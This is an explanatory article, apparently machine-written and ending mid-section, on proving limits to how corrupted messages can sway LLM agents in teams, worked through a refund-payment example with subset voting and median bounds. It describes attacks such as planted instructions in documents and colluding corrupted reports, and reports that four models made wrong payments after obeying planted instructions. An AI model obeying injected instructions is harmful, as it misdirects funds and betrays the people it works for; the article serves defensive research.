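# Certified robustness of multi-agent LLM systems against corrupted messages

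## Teams of language models, corrupted messages and what a certificate promises

A multi-agent LLM system is a team of programs, each built on a large language model (LLM), that work on a task together by sending one another messages. An attacker who controls some of those messages may be able to steer the agents that read them. Certified robustness is a mathematically proved limit on how far any attack of a stated extent, known or unknown, can influence what an agent does. Most of the proofs rely on a procedure in which the agent decides many times, each time from a different part of the messages it has received, and then combines the decisions by a vote or, when they are numbers, by a median.

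Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as an autonomous system built on a language model that keeps state over several turns, makes plans, and acts by using tools or communicating with other agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, require a team to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. By this definition, ten agents that run on the same model are a team, but one agent that queries its model ten times is not. The defences in question are of the second kind, in which a single agent protects itself by querying its own model repeatedly.

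Developers use teams of agents because they can perform better than a single agent. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several subagents beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal research evaluation. Team members often exchange plain text. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) studies insider attacks on groups of LLM agents that debate a question. Each agent's prompt contains the question and the agent's own previous answer, followed by the other agents' arguments and answers, with nothing to show which argument to believe.

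The example used throughout is a request to refund $120 on an order, taken from *PCM* (2026), a proposal for verifiable messages between agents. Suppose that a payments agent in a team of ten has to settle this request. The other nine agents have each looked into the case and each sends one report, so the payments agent receives n = 9 messages. It must then choose one of three actions: pay the refund, refuse it, or pass the case to a human. The reports overlap because each of the nine agents has seen enough to form a view. If only one of them had seen the delivery record, voting could not make up for the loss of that agent's report.

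### The threat model

A corrupted message is one whose content the attacker has chosen freely. It might be a false claim that the parcel never arrived, an instruction to ignore the other reports, or a fluent imitation of an honest colleague who has reached the wrong conclusion. The threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do, lets the attacker corrupt up to C of the n messages at each decision, and the agent does not know which ones. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced this threat model along with a defence called the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). The defence was designed for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), not for language models, but the threat model applies to text unchanged.

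The attacker may know exactly how the agent reaches its decisions and may write the C messages so that they support one another. However, the other n − C messages reach the agent as their senders wrote them, the number of messages stays at nine, and the attacker cannot alter the agent's own records or the code that counts the votes.

An attacker can get into this position by intercepting a message or by taking over the colleague that sends it. Digital signatures help against interception but not against a captured colleague, because, as *PCM* argues, a signature proves who sent a message, and here the sender is the party in doubt. Signatures are still important for holding each colleague to a single message. Without them, one captured colleague could pose as five, and a bound on C would be useless.

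Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use "Byzantine agent", an older term from distributed computing, for a team member that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or fault. The term also covers an honest model that invents facts. The proof needs no extra work to cover this case, since a limit that holds for the worst possible message also holds for any other bad one. However, the invented facts still use up part of the allowance C.

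A cautious defender must also count an honest agent's report towards C if it repeats a falsehood that the attacker planted with that agent earlier. Chu describes how one compromised subagent can spread its influence through a whole team in this way. Sun and colleagues justify a small C by arguing that an attacker must spend resources on every channel. That is more plausible for radio links between drones than for LLM agents, which may share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence. Yang and colleagues expect LLM agents to behave in correlated ways for this reason. One poisoned web page could in principle corrupt several of the nine reports at once.

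Sun and colleagues require C to be less than n/2, so at most four of the nine. Some such limit is unavoidable for an agent that has only the reports. If five corrupted reports favour refusal and four honest ones favour payment, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the five were honest and the four corrupted, so no rule can give the right answer in both cases. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which LLMs answer questions from retrieved documents. They note that unless the useful documents outnumber the malicious ones, even a human could not answer accurately from the documents alone. A particular certificate may tolerate far fewer corrupted reports than this limit allows.

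### Why a limit on the size of a change does not fit

Much of the earlier work on certified robustness concerns images, where the attacker is usually limited in a different way. The attacker may alter every pixel, but only so slightly that the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers measure the total alteration with a norm, often the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an alteration of ℓ2 size 1 could shift one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

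No comparable measure works for a rewritten report. Adding "never" to "the parcel arrived" reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. An attacker who controls one of the agents also has no reason to stay close to the original wording. Sun and colleagues observe that replacing a word, sticking a patch onto an image or shifting a signal by some bits all produce large distances in such norms, so defences built for small distances do not apply. Their threat model counts the changed messages and does not limit how much each one changes.

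Limiting the size of a corruption makes sense when messages are numbers. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies LLM agents that each start from a number between 0 and 1 and try to agree on a value. Its guarantee covers reported values that are off by a bounded amount. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) certifies each agent's action in a reinforcement-learning team under the same kind of bound. Neither guarantee covers a number that the attacker picks without such a bound, or text such as a paragraph of invented reasons for refusing a refund.

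### Surviving an attack and proving a limit

Many defences for LLM teams have been tested in experiments but not proved to work. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical test. Three randomly chosen members of a nine-agent team replaced the final answer in every message they shared with one fixed wrong answer and insisted that it was correct. The defended team did better than a rival method on all five benchmarks, by 5.8 points on one set of algebra problems. This is useful evidence about attackers who behave in that way, but it does not show whether attackers who varied their answers, or argued plausibly for the wrong one, would do better or worse. The paper limits its conclusion to the corruption protocol it tested.

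The history of the subject supports this caution. Cohen and colleagues note that when an attack on an image classifier fails, one can conclude only that this particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that had looked sound. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains how defences fail in LLM agents that store memories. A filter that flags unusual entries works only if forged entries look unusual, but an attacker can make a forgery look ordinary, or plant so many similar ones that they become the norm.

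A certificate gives a lower bound on the same quantity. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) reports both a certified bound and attack results for a single classifier of handwritten digits. For more than half of the test images, it certifies that no change to 8 or fewer pixels would alter the classification. Against existing attacks, the classifier withstood changes of up to 31 pixels in the median case. The true limit for a typical digit therefore lies between these figures. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure, and attack results alone don't show how far it could fall.

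### The four parts of a certificate

To read a certificate, one needs to know what the attacker may change, what the proof guarantees, with what probability, and under which conditions. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a defence for LLM agents whose memory other users can write to, covers most of this in one definition. A memory system is (t, δ)-secure if, for any attacker who inserts at most t forged entries, the probability of a malicious response is at most δ. A malicious response is one that makes the false claim the attacker picked in advance, so a secure system avoids that claim with probability at least 1 − δ.

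A certificate's conditions include the details of the system, which can matter more than anything else. Sharma's agent retrieves a pool of entries and answers five times, each time from five entries drawn at random from the pool. With one forged entry in a pool of 20, the bound δ is 10.4 per cent. In a pool of 11, it is 41.5 per cent, which makes the certificate a poor one even though the attacker and the guarantee are the same.

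Certificates use probability in different ways. In Sharma's definition, δ bounds the chance that forged entries appear in enough of the draws to win the vote. Levine and Feizi state their guarantee with probability 1 − α, where α is the risk of misjudging the classifier's behaviour from a sample of its decisions. The payments agent may not need probability. If it decides from k = 2 reports at a time, nine reports give only 36 pairs, and it can use every one. If it uses only D of them, the guarantee becomes probabilistic again. Whenever the guarantee is probabilistic, the randomness comes from the defender's draws, and the attacker's skill does not affect it as long as the attacker cannot predict those draws.

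The agent can check some conditions itself. AME's certificate for a choice among separate actions requires the winning action to have enough votes, and the agent can count them at every decision. If there are too few, that decision has no certificate, although the attack may well fail anyway. Other conditions concern the system around the agent. Yang and colleagues say a defence may depend on authenticated identities, a bounded membership and a trusted coordinator, among other things, and warn that a change in membership during a run can invalidate it. Other conditions apply to the model. Xiang and colleagues mostly use greedy decoding, in which the LLM always picks the most likely next word, because the same documents then always produce the same answer and the analysis can be exact.

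### Benign actions and unchanged actions

The guarantee has two main versions. The payments agent decides once from each of the 36 pairs of reports. Each result is a base decision, and the action with the most votes is the ensemble decision. A pair is a clean subset if neither report is corrupted, and a contaminated subset otherwise.

Suppose that before any attack, when all nine reports are as honest colleagues wrote them, 31 pairs lead the agent to pay and 5 lead it to pass the case to a human. The benign action set contains every action that some subset of the uncorrupted messages would lead the agent to take, here paying and passing the case on. A benign-action certificate is a proof that the ensemble decision lies in this set, whatever the attacker has written. In this example it rules out refusal, but the attack may still have changed the decision from paying to passing the case on.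 The certificate does not require the agent to list the set, which it cannot do under attack because it never sees the reports that the attacker replaced.

Such a certificate is more useful the more the honest reports agree. If even one of the 36 pairs had led to refusal, all three actions would be benign and the certificate would exclude none of them.

An unchanged-action certificate proves that the ensemble decision is the one the same procedure would have produced from the original nine reports, without the attack. In the example, that decision is to pay. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a guarantee of this kind, called per-state action stability, for reinforcement-learning agents whose training data an attacker has poisoned. It guarantees that the agent picks the same action in a given situation as it would have picked after clean training. This matters in situations such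 as braking for a pedestrian, where a different action is unacceptable even if some reading of the evidence makes it reasonable. Under a vote, an unchanged action is always benign as well, because an action cannot win the original vote without the support of at least one uncorrupted subset. A benign action can still differ from the original one, so the unchanged-action certificate is the stronger of the two and harder to obtain.

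Neither version certifies that the action is correct. If the other nine agents all misread the order, the agent may pay a refund that nobody owes, even though no message was corrupted and both certificates hold.

### From noisy images to agents' messages

The idea behind these proofs comes from randomized smoothing, in which a program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's alteration, the original and the altered image produce nearly the same mixture of noisy copies, so the vote can shift only by a bounded amount. Others had proved looser guarantees for this method before Cohen and colleagues found the exact one for Gaussian noise in 2019. Their classifier reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against alterations of ℓ2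 size below 0.5. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside, so people could later apply the same reasoning to language models that they can query but not inspect.

Instead of adding noise, Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation hides most of an image's pixels at random, classifies what is left, and repeats. On images of digits with 784 pixels each, they kept 45 pixels at a time and still classified about 97 per cent of the test images correctly. If an attacker has changed 8 pixels, roughly 62 per cent of the possible selections of 45 contain none of them, and the attack has no effect on those selections, however much the attacker changed the 8 pixels.

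An attacker who controls a message can change it to anything, just as one who controls a pixel can give it any colour, and in 2022 Sun and colleagues adapted the method from pixels to messages. They objected that the earlier certificate holds only with high probability for a single decision, and that this probability shrinks as an agent makes more decisions. When there are few messages, their method, AME, avoids this problem by using every subset of them. It also covers numerical actions and the reward an agent collects over time. Their paper, *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*, appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In its main experiments, agents that were not language models gathered food in a simulated world or managed inventory, and told one another what they had observed.

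Versions for language models appeared from 2024 onward, each for a related problem. Xiang and colleagues divided retrieved documents into separate groups, had the LLM answer from each group alone and combined the answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also uses retrieved texts but draws overlapping subsets, by default three texts out of eight. Sharma used random subsets of an agent's memory, and Hu and colleagues returned to Gaussian noise for agents that negotiate over a number.

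Lee and colleagues study the setting closest to the payments agent's, in which LLM agents exchange written answers over a network. Their method, however, is a filter in which each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to a fixed number of those it rates below its own. If the network is sufficiently well connected, and no agent has more Byzantine neighbours than that number, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee is about scores assigned by the agent's own model, which can rate a persuasive falsehood highly.

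None of these five works proves a certificate for an LLM agent that votes over random subsets of other agents' messages. The proof for that case has to come from AME, whose argument counts subsets and does not depend on what kind of program turns a subset into a decision. Only experiments with language models can show whether a model decides sensibly when it sees two reports out of nine.

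## Voting over actions chosen from random subsets of messages

An agent that uses AME asks its model to choose an action based on one subset of the n messages at a time, never all n at once, and then takes the action chosen most often. For each of the 36 pairs of messages, the payments agent would put its own records and the two reports into a prompt, ask its model to choose between paying, refusing and passing the case to a human, and record the answer. Sun and colleagues give nine messages taken two at a time as an example of a manageable workload.

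Their agents are trained with no attacker present. At each step, the agent receives its own history of observations and a fresh random selection of k messages, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves its choices. The same network later makes all the base decisions, so the defence adds computing time to each decision but needs no extra models. A language model has normally not been trained this way. The proofs still hold, but the base decisions may be worse, and the proofs are of little use if those decisions are poor.

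The proofs require each base decision to depend only on the agent's own records and the k messages in the subset. Sun and colleagues consider messages that share one format and whose order carries no information, but a language model may answer differently when two reports are swapped. The payments agent should therefore list the reports in a fixed order, such as alphabetically by sender. It must not carry notes over from one pair to the next, because a corrupted report could then influence pairs that do not contain it. It also needs a fixed rule for answers that name none of the three actions, such as counting them as votes for a human.

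### Clean and contaminated subsets

There are binom(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k messages out of n. A subset is clean if all k of its messages come from the n − C uncorrupted ones, so there are binom(n − C, k) clean subsets. The other binom(n, k) − binom(n − C, k) subsets are contaminated.

For nine reports, two of them corrupted, and subsets of two:

- all pairs: binom(9, 2) = (9 × 8)/2 = 36
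- clean pairs: binom(7, 2) = (7 × 6)/2 = 21
- contaminated pairs: 36 − 21 = 15

A direct count confirms the last figure. Each of the two corrupted reports pairs with seven honest ones, which makes 14 pairs, and the two corrupted reports pair with each other, which makes 15. The agent can work out these numbers without knowing which reports are corrupted. Corrupting fewer than C reports contaminates fewer pairs, so 15 is the worst case.

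Grouping the reports into pairs gives the attacker more influence, because at least one of the two corrupted reports (22 per cent of the nine) appears in 42 per cent of the pairs.

### The benign-action certificate

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of actions, the winning action belongs to the benign action set if it has more votes than there are contaminated subsets.

If the winning action has more votes than there are contaminated subsets, it is benign. At least one of its votes must have come from a clean subset. The attacker has not changed any message in that subset, so the agent would have reached the same base decision from it without the attack. The winner is therefore an action that some subset of the uncorrupted messages leads to, which is the definition of a benign action. The same holds when actions tie for first place, because each of them has enough votes.

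For the payments agent, the winner needs more than 15 votes, so 16 out of 36 suffice.

The threshold assumes that the attacker wins every contaminated pair, even though 14 of the 15 also contain an honest report. Sun and colleagues consider this uncommon in practice, because attackers are seldom so well informed. The assumption is more plausible for language models, since one corrupted report can evidently outweigh an honest one in the same prompt. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) had five models assemble payments from five documents. In 54 of the 80 cases, an attacker had planted instructions in one document. When given all five documents together, four models made the wrong payment in 72 to 100 per cent of the attacked cases, even though the other four documents were honest. The fifth model, Claude Opus 4.8, never did.

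### How the attacker's choice can pass the test

Suppose both corrupted reports call for refusal, and the model chooses refusal for all 15 contaminated pairs. Of the 21 clean pairs, ten lead to payment, ten to referral to a human, and one to refusal, perhaps because both reports in that pair mention an earlier refund on the account.

| | Pay | Refuse | Pass to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 clean pairs | 10 | 1 | 10 |
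| 15 contaminated pairs | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| All 36 pairs | 10 | 16 | 10 |

Refusal wins with 16 votes, and the certificate holds. The certificate is also correct, since one clean pair chose refusal. But the attacker gets the refusal it wanted, even though 20 of the 21 clean pairs chose something else.

The weakness is that the definition of the benign action set treats an action chosen from one subset the same as an action chosen from nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues argue that these actions can count as good because a well-trained agent is likely to take them when nobody is attacking it. This is reasonable for an agent whose training rewarded it for acting well on random selections of k messages, but less convincing for a language model, which may draw a strange conclusion from two unrepresentative reports.

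The vote counts often support a stronger conclusion than the bare certificate. If the winner has v votes, at least v − 15 of them came from clean pairs. A winner with 26 votes therefore has the votes of at least 11 of the 21 clean pairs, a majority. Contaminated pairs can add at most 15 votes to the winner's lead over the runner-up, so a lead of more than 15 proves that the winner also came first among the clean pairs. In the example the lead is only six. An agent that handles money could insist on one of these stricter tests, using the votes it has already counted.

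### The unchanged-action certificate

The stronger guarantee starts from the votes that the nine reports would have produced without an attack. Corrupting two reports can change the votes of at most 15 pairs, since the other 21 contain only clean reports. Each changed vote can move from the original winner to a rival, reducing the winner's lead over that rival by two. The decision therefore stays the same if the winner's original lead over every rival exceeds 30.

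If there are only two possible actions, this requires a vote of 34 to 2, which the attack can reduce to 19 to 17 at worst. A vote of 33 to 3 could become 18 to 18, and the outcome would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. With three actions, a split of 33, 2 and 1 is enough because the lead is 31.

The condition can also be checked against one rival action at a time. In the earlier example, 31 honest pairs favoured payment, 5 favoured referral to a human and none favoured refusal. Payment leads referral by only 26 votes, so an attacker who controls the 15 contaminated pairs might be able to make referral win by 20 votes to 16. Payment leads refusal by 31 votes. Even if all 15 contaminated pairs switch from payment to refusal, payment still leads refusal by 16 votes to 15, so the attacker cannot bring about a refusal. A developer who fears one wrong action far more than another can check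 the lead over that action.

Sun and colleagues prove the benign-action version for AME. The argument for an unchanged action comes from Levine and Feizi, who proved it for images and worked with shares of the vote instead of counts. Their quantity Δ is the share of subsets that contain at least one altered element:

Δ = 1 − binom(n − C, k)/binom(n, k)

By the theorem, altering C elements changes no outcome's share of the votes by more than Δ, which is 15/36, or about 0.42, for the payments agent. One test that follows requires the winner's share minus Δ to exceed one half. Another requires the winner to lead the runner-up by more than 2Δ, which here means more than 30 of the 36 votes.

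When the agent has counted every subset, the test on the lead accepts every result that the one-half test accepts. It also accepts 33, 2 and 1 votes, which the one-half test rejects because 33/36 − 15/36 is exactly one half, not more. Levine and Feizi nevertheless used the one-half test in their experiments. An image has far too many subsets to try them all, and estimating the shares of several outcomes at once from a sample introduces more error than estimating one.

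Both certificates assume that the attacker rewrites messages but does not change how many there are. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *MMCert*, extend the unchanged-action condition to attackers who add or delete parts of an input. Their work concerns models that combine several kinds of data, such as a camera image and a depth image of a road. Applied to nine reports in pairs, their condition has a simple reading:

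- An extra report creates nine new pairs and leaves the 36 old ones intact, so the winner's lead must exceed nine votes.
- Deleting a report removes eight pairs, and the lead must exceed eight.
- Rewriting a report removes eight honest votes and replaces them with eight that the attacker may control, so the lead must exceed 16.

An attacker who can alter a colleague's report is thus more dangerous than one who can only slip an additional report into the pile.

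### When the honest messages all agree

The two certificates give the same guarantee if every subset of the uncorrupted messages leads to the same action. If all 36 honest pairs lead to payment, payment is the only benign action. Sixteen votes for the winner are then enough to prove that it is payment, without a lead of more than 30.

Pandey and colleagues build their defence on an assumption of this kind. Their agent reads each source alone (k = 1) and votes separately on each part of the payment that several sources report, such as the payee's name. They assume that the model extracts the one true value from every honest source. With n independent sources, C of them corrupted, the true value gets at least n − C votes and any false value gets at most C, so the agent can identify the true value if n > 2C. Unlike the other two certificates, this one concerns correctness.

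In the experiment with five sources, at most one of them corrupted, the defence approved no wrong payment with any of the five models, including the four that followed the planted instructions. It held back at most 3.8 per cent of payments when there was no attack. The attacks were of three fixed types (a changed payee, account or amount), and nobody tested an attacker who adapted its text to the live models. The guarantee covers any type of attack, provided the assumption about honest sources holds. Invoices and purchase orders can plausibly meet that assumption for a payee's name. Nine colleagues' opinions on whether a customer deserves a refund are less likely to meet it, and for such judgements the benign action set may well contain several actions.

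### Checking a certificate during an attack

The agent can run the 16-vote test on the messages as it received them, because the test needs only the vote counts and an assumed value of C.

The condition for an unchanged action is harder to check because the original votes are not available during an attack. The bound works in both directions, so a lead of more than 30 in the received votes proves that the original votes had the same winner. However, an attack reduces the lead even when it fails. If all 36 pairs originally favour payment and the attacker turns 15 of them against it, payment still wins by 21 to 15, but a lead of six is too small to prove that the action is unchanged.

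Pandey and colleagues describe the same reduction in tolerance for sources read one at a time. Their threshold rule tolerates up to (n − 1)/2 corrupted sources, rounded down, but a test on the lead that must still succeed after the attack tolerates only (n − 1)/4. For subsets of any size, unanimous honest votes are sure to pass such a test only if there are more than four times as many subsets in total as contaminated ones. Nine reports form 36 pairs, and one corrupted report contaminates 8 of them. This meets the condition, since 36 exceeds 4 × 8, but two corrupted reports would not.

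An attacker can also make the 16-vote test fail. Suppose that 14 of the clean pairs favour payment and 7 favour a human, and the attacker puts all 15 contaminated votes on refusal. Refusal wins with 15 votes but correctly gets no certificate, because no clean pair chose it. AME as Sun and colleagues define it would still refuse the refund. A cautious developer might instead have the agent pass every uncertified case to a human. Pandey and colleagues call this kind of guarantee safety with abstention, meaning that the agent either returns the right value or declines to act. The attacker can then no longer force a refusal this way, but it can still cause delay whenever the honest reports are divided enough.

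The test is sure to succeed if at least 16 of the 21 clean pairs agree. More generally, unanimous clean subsets are sure to pass only if they outnumber the contaminated ones. With three corrupted reports, there are 15 clean pairs and 21 contaminated ones, and the test requires 22 votes. Even unanimous clean pairs fall short of that number, so the test could succeed only if some contaminated pairs happened to vote with them. The attacker can instead use all 21 contaminated pairs to make refusal win the vote, though without a certificate.

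A developer can find out beforehand how often certificates will be available by running the agent on honest reports. If at least 31 of the 36 pairs vote for the same action, at least 16 of those votes will remain if any two reports are corrupted, so the winner, whichever action it is, will pass the test. The table gives the corresponding numbers for one, two and three corrupted reports out of nine.

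| Corrupted reports | Clean pairs | Contaminated pairs | Votes received that certify a benign action | Agreeing honest pairs that guarantee this certificate | Closest two-way honest vote that certifies an unchanged action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 27 to 9 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 31 | 34 to 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | 22 | impossible | impossible |

Sun and colleagues remark that the voting condition is easy to satisfy when C is much smaller than n, as with one corrupted report out of nine. With two corrupted reports, the payments agent needs near-unanimity among honest pairs to guarantee a certificate in advance.

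### Models that answer at random

Both proofs treat the base decision for each subset as one definite action, although the networks that Sun and colleagues trained produce a probability for each action when the list of actions is finite. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and many systems then draw the next token at random from these probabilities.

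Sampling the model's output at random leaves the counting argument valid but can make the certificate uninformative. Sixteen votes still prove that at least one clean pair produced the winning action on this occasion. However, the benign action set includes every action a subset may lead to, and a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero. If an honest pair of reports leads to refusal once in 1,000 draws, refusal counts as benign, and by the same reasoning so do payment and passing the case on. The certificate then proves only that the agent will take one of the three actions available to it.

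The unchanged-action certificate has no single original decision to preserve, because the agent may reach different decisions on two occasions from the same nine honest reports. A version of the guarantee still holds for average probabilities, since a clean pair gives each action the same probability with and without the attack, which is all that Levine and Feizi's argument requires. If one action's probability, averaged over all 36 pairs, exceeds every other action's by more than 2Δ, that action remains the most probable whatever the attacker writes. But the agent observes only one draw from each pair, so the action that wins the vote may not be the one with the highest average probability.

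### Switching the randomness off

Greedy decoding is the obvious fix because each subset then leads to one answer, and Xiang and colleagues use it for the same reason. The certificate then covers only agents that use greedy decoding. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, distinguishes the random model from a fixed rule for extracting a decision from it, and notes that measures of vulnerability based on the two can differ. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to paying and 0.4 to refusing always pays under greedy decoding but refuses 40% of the time under random sampling.

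Greedy decoding is also less repeatable than it appears. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins.

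Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the most likely token. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each text alone and then in batches of 32. The token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 per cent. At all 62, the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, which was true of 4.3 per cent of all steps. When they repeated the run without batching, nothing changed.

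A rate of 0.19 per cent is small for an agent that answers with one word. It matters more for a model that writes out its reasoning first, since one different word can change the text that follows. In the same authors' tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes before they applied their remedy, though many of those differences may not have affected the answer.

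Batching could also weaken a certificate by giving an attacker some influence over the clean pairs. If the payments agent submits all 36 pairs as one batch, an unusually long corrupted report could in principle change the shape of the whole calculation, and so change the rounding in pairs that do not contain it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did not test such an attack, but they found that the effect of batching depends strongly on text length. In one model, batching altered the gap between the top two scores at about 54 per cent of steps when the texts were 256 tokens long, and at none when they were 512 tokens.

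There are several ways to remove the effect, all of which cost computing time:

- An agent with its own hardware can run each pair separately on fixed software, so that the calculation depends only on that pair.
- It can use software whose results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for such a mode in SGLang, a program that runs language models.
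- It can store numbers with more digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens at 32-bit precision, at roughly twice the cost in memory and computation.

As a remedy, they trained the model to separate its top two scores more widely. The share of solutions that differed fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, and accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 2.9 points. This is not enough for a proof, because the remaining differences can still occur in clean subsets.

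If a developer can limit the number of clean pairs that rounding might change, the certificates can account for them. With at most two such pairs, the agent treats 17 pairs as unreliable instead of 15, so certifying an action as benign requires 18 votes and certifying it as unchanged requires a lead of more than 34. A measured rate only estimates this limit and may not carry over to other software. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the component that computes attention (the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another), the generated text changed for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

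An agent can also keep the random drawing if it assigns each pair a seed (the number from which the software generates its random draws) before the reports arrive. Each base decision is then again determined by the pair's contents, so both proofs apply. SGLang's repeatable mode accepts a separate seed for each request. Seeds control only the drawing, so the agent still has to deal with rounding.

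Under fixed seeds, the benign action set contains the actions that the 36 honest pairs would produce with those seeds. If each honest pair has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a refusal, refusal enters the set in about 3.5 per cent of cases instead of always.

### Counting only confident votes

A developer can also ignore improbable actions. For each pair, the agent reads the model's probability for each of the three actions and counts the pair's vote only if one probability reaches a threshold, say 0.9. Otherwise the pair abstains. The benign action set then contains only actions to which some honest pair gives a probability of at least 0.9, so it excludes a refusal that has a one-in-1,000 chance.

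The proof stays the same, and the winner still needs 16 votes. Abstentions make that number harder to reach, so a higher threshold makes the certificate more meaningful but available less often. Refusal, the attacker's choice, can still win by 16 votes to 10 and 10, but the one clean pair that supports it must now do so with confidence.

The choice of threshold matters because rounding affects probabilities as well as tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across repeated runs on several types of processor. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would lie in the middle of this unstable range. A threshold of 0.9 or higher is safer, although a pair whose probability is almost exactly at the threshold could still fall above it in one run and below it in another.

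This method suits a model that answers directly with the name of an action. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability it gives to "refuse" at the end depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. The agent could estimate the overall probability by querying the model many times about each pair, but 20 answers per pair would mean 720 runs for a single refund. It could instead generate the reasoning greedily and apply the threshold only to the final word. The vote would then again depend on every earlier token being the same in each run, and rounding is more likely to change a token somewhere in a long chain of reasoning.

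## Numerical actions: taking the median or adding noise

A vote works badly when the action is a number. Suppose the payments agent may refund any amount, and the evidence suggests that only part of the $120 is due. Two of the nine reports are corrupted. The model proposes a different whole-dollar amount for each of the 21 clean pairs, from $80 to $100. These proposals are close together, but each amount gets only one vote. If the attacker makes the model propose $0 for all 15 contaminated pairs, $0 wins by 15 votes to one.

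Rounding helps only if it is very coarse. If proposals are rounded to the nearest $10, the largest group of clean pairs has ten votes (for $90), still fewer than the attacker's 15. Averaging is worse, because a single extreme value can move an average any distance. If the contaminated pairs propose $1 million each, the average of all 36 proposals is about $417,000. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives. An attacker can mislead it by sending extreme coordinates.

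For numerical actions, AME therefore takes the median, the middle value when the proposals are sorted. With 36 proposals, this is the midpoint between the 18th and the 19th. The 21 clean proposals have a median of $90. Adding fifteen proposals of $0 lowers the median to $82.50, and adding fifteen of $1 million instead raises it to $97.50. When an action consists of several numbers, AME takes the median of each one separately. In Sun and colleagues' inventory task, for instance, an agent decides how much of each of three products to restock, so AME takes three medians.

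### The range the median cannot leave

Sun and colleagues prove that if clean subsets are more than half of all subsets, each coordinate of the ensemble decision lies between two values that clean subsets proposed. In symbols, the condition is

binom(n − C, k) > ½ binom(n, k)

The payments agent meets this condition, with 21 clean pairs out of 36. At least 18 of the 36 proposals are at or below the median. Only 15 proposals come from contaminated pairs, so at least three of those 18 come from clean ones. Likewise, at least three clean proposals are at or above the median. The median therefore lies between clean proposals or equals one, whatever the contaminated pairs proposed. For an action with several coordinates, the argument applies to each coordinate separately, although the bounds for different coordinates may come from different clean pairs.

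Counting the proposals gives a slightly tighter bound than the theorem states. At least three clean proposals lie on each side of the median, so the median falls between the third-smallest and third-largest clean proposals, here $82 and $98. One or two strange answers from clean pairs therefore cannot widen this range. With only one corrupted report, the limits are the tenth-smallest and tenth-largest of 28 clean proposals.

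The condition depends only on n, C and k, so a developer can check it before the agent runs. If it is met, the guarantee holds for every decision, however much the clean pairs disagree, whereas each vote has to be certified separately and may fail. But disagreement widens the range, and a wide range is a weak guarantee. The condition fails if three of the nine reports are corrupted, because 21 of the 36 pairs are then contaminated and the attacker can set the median to any value. Reading the reports one at a time would still work, since six of the nine are clean. Sun and colleagues note that k = 1 meets the condition whenever C is less than n/2. As with a vote, the guarantee becomes probabilistic if the agent samples only some of the subsets.

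The unchanged-action certificate also has a numerical counterpart. Changing 15 of 36 values can move the median by at most 15 places in the sorted list, so after the attack it lies between the 3rd and the 34th of the values that the nine honest reports would have produced. A developer who runs the agent on honest reports can use this range to bound how far any two corrupted reports could have moved each decision.

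### Passing left or right of an obstacle

Sun and colleagues argue that values inside the range are usually safe. If some uncorrupted messages suggest driving at 40 miles per hour and others at 50, then 45 is safe too. They concede that the range may contain unsafe actions in extreme cases, but this can easily happen with steering.

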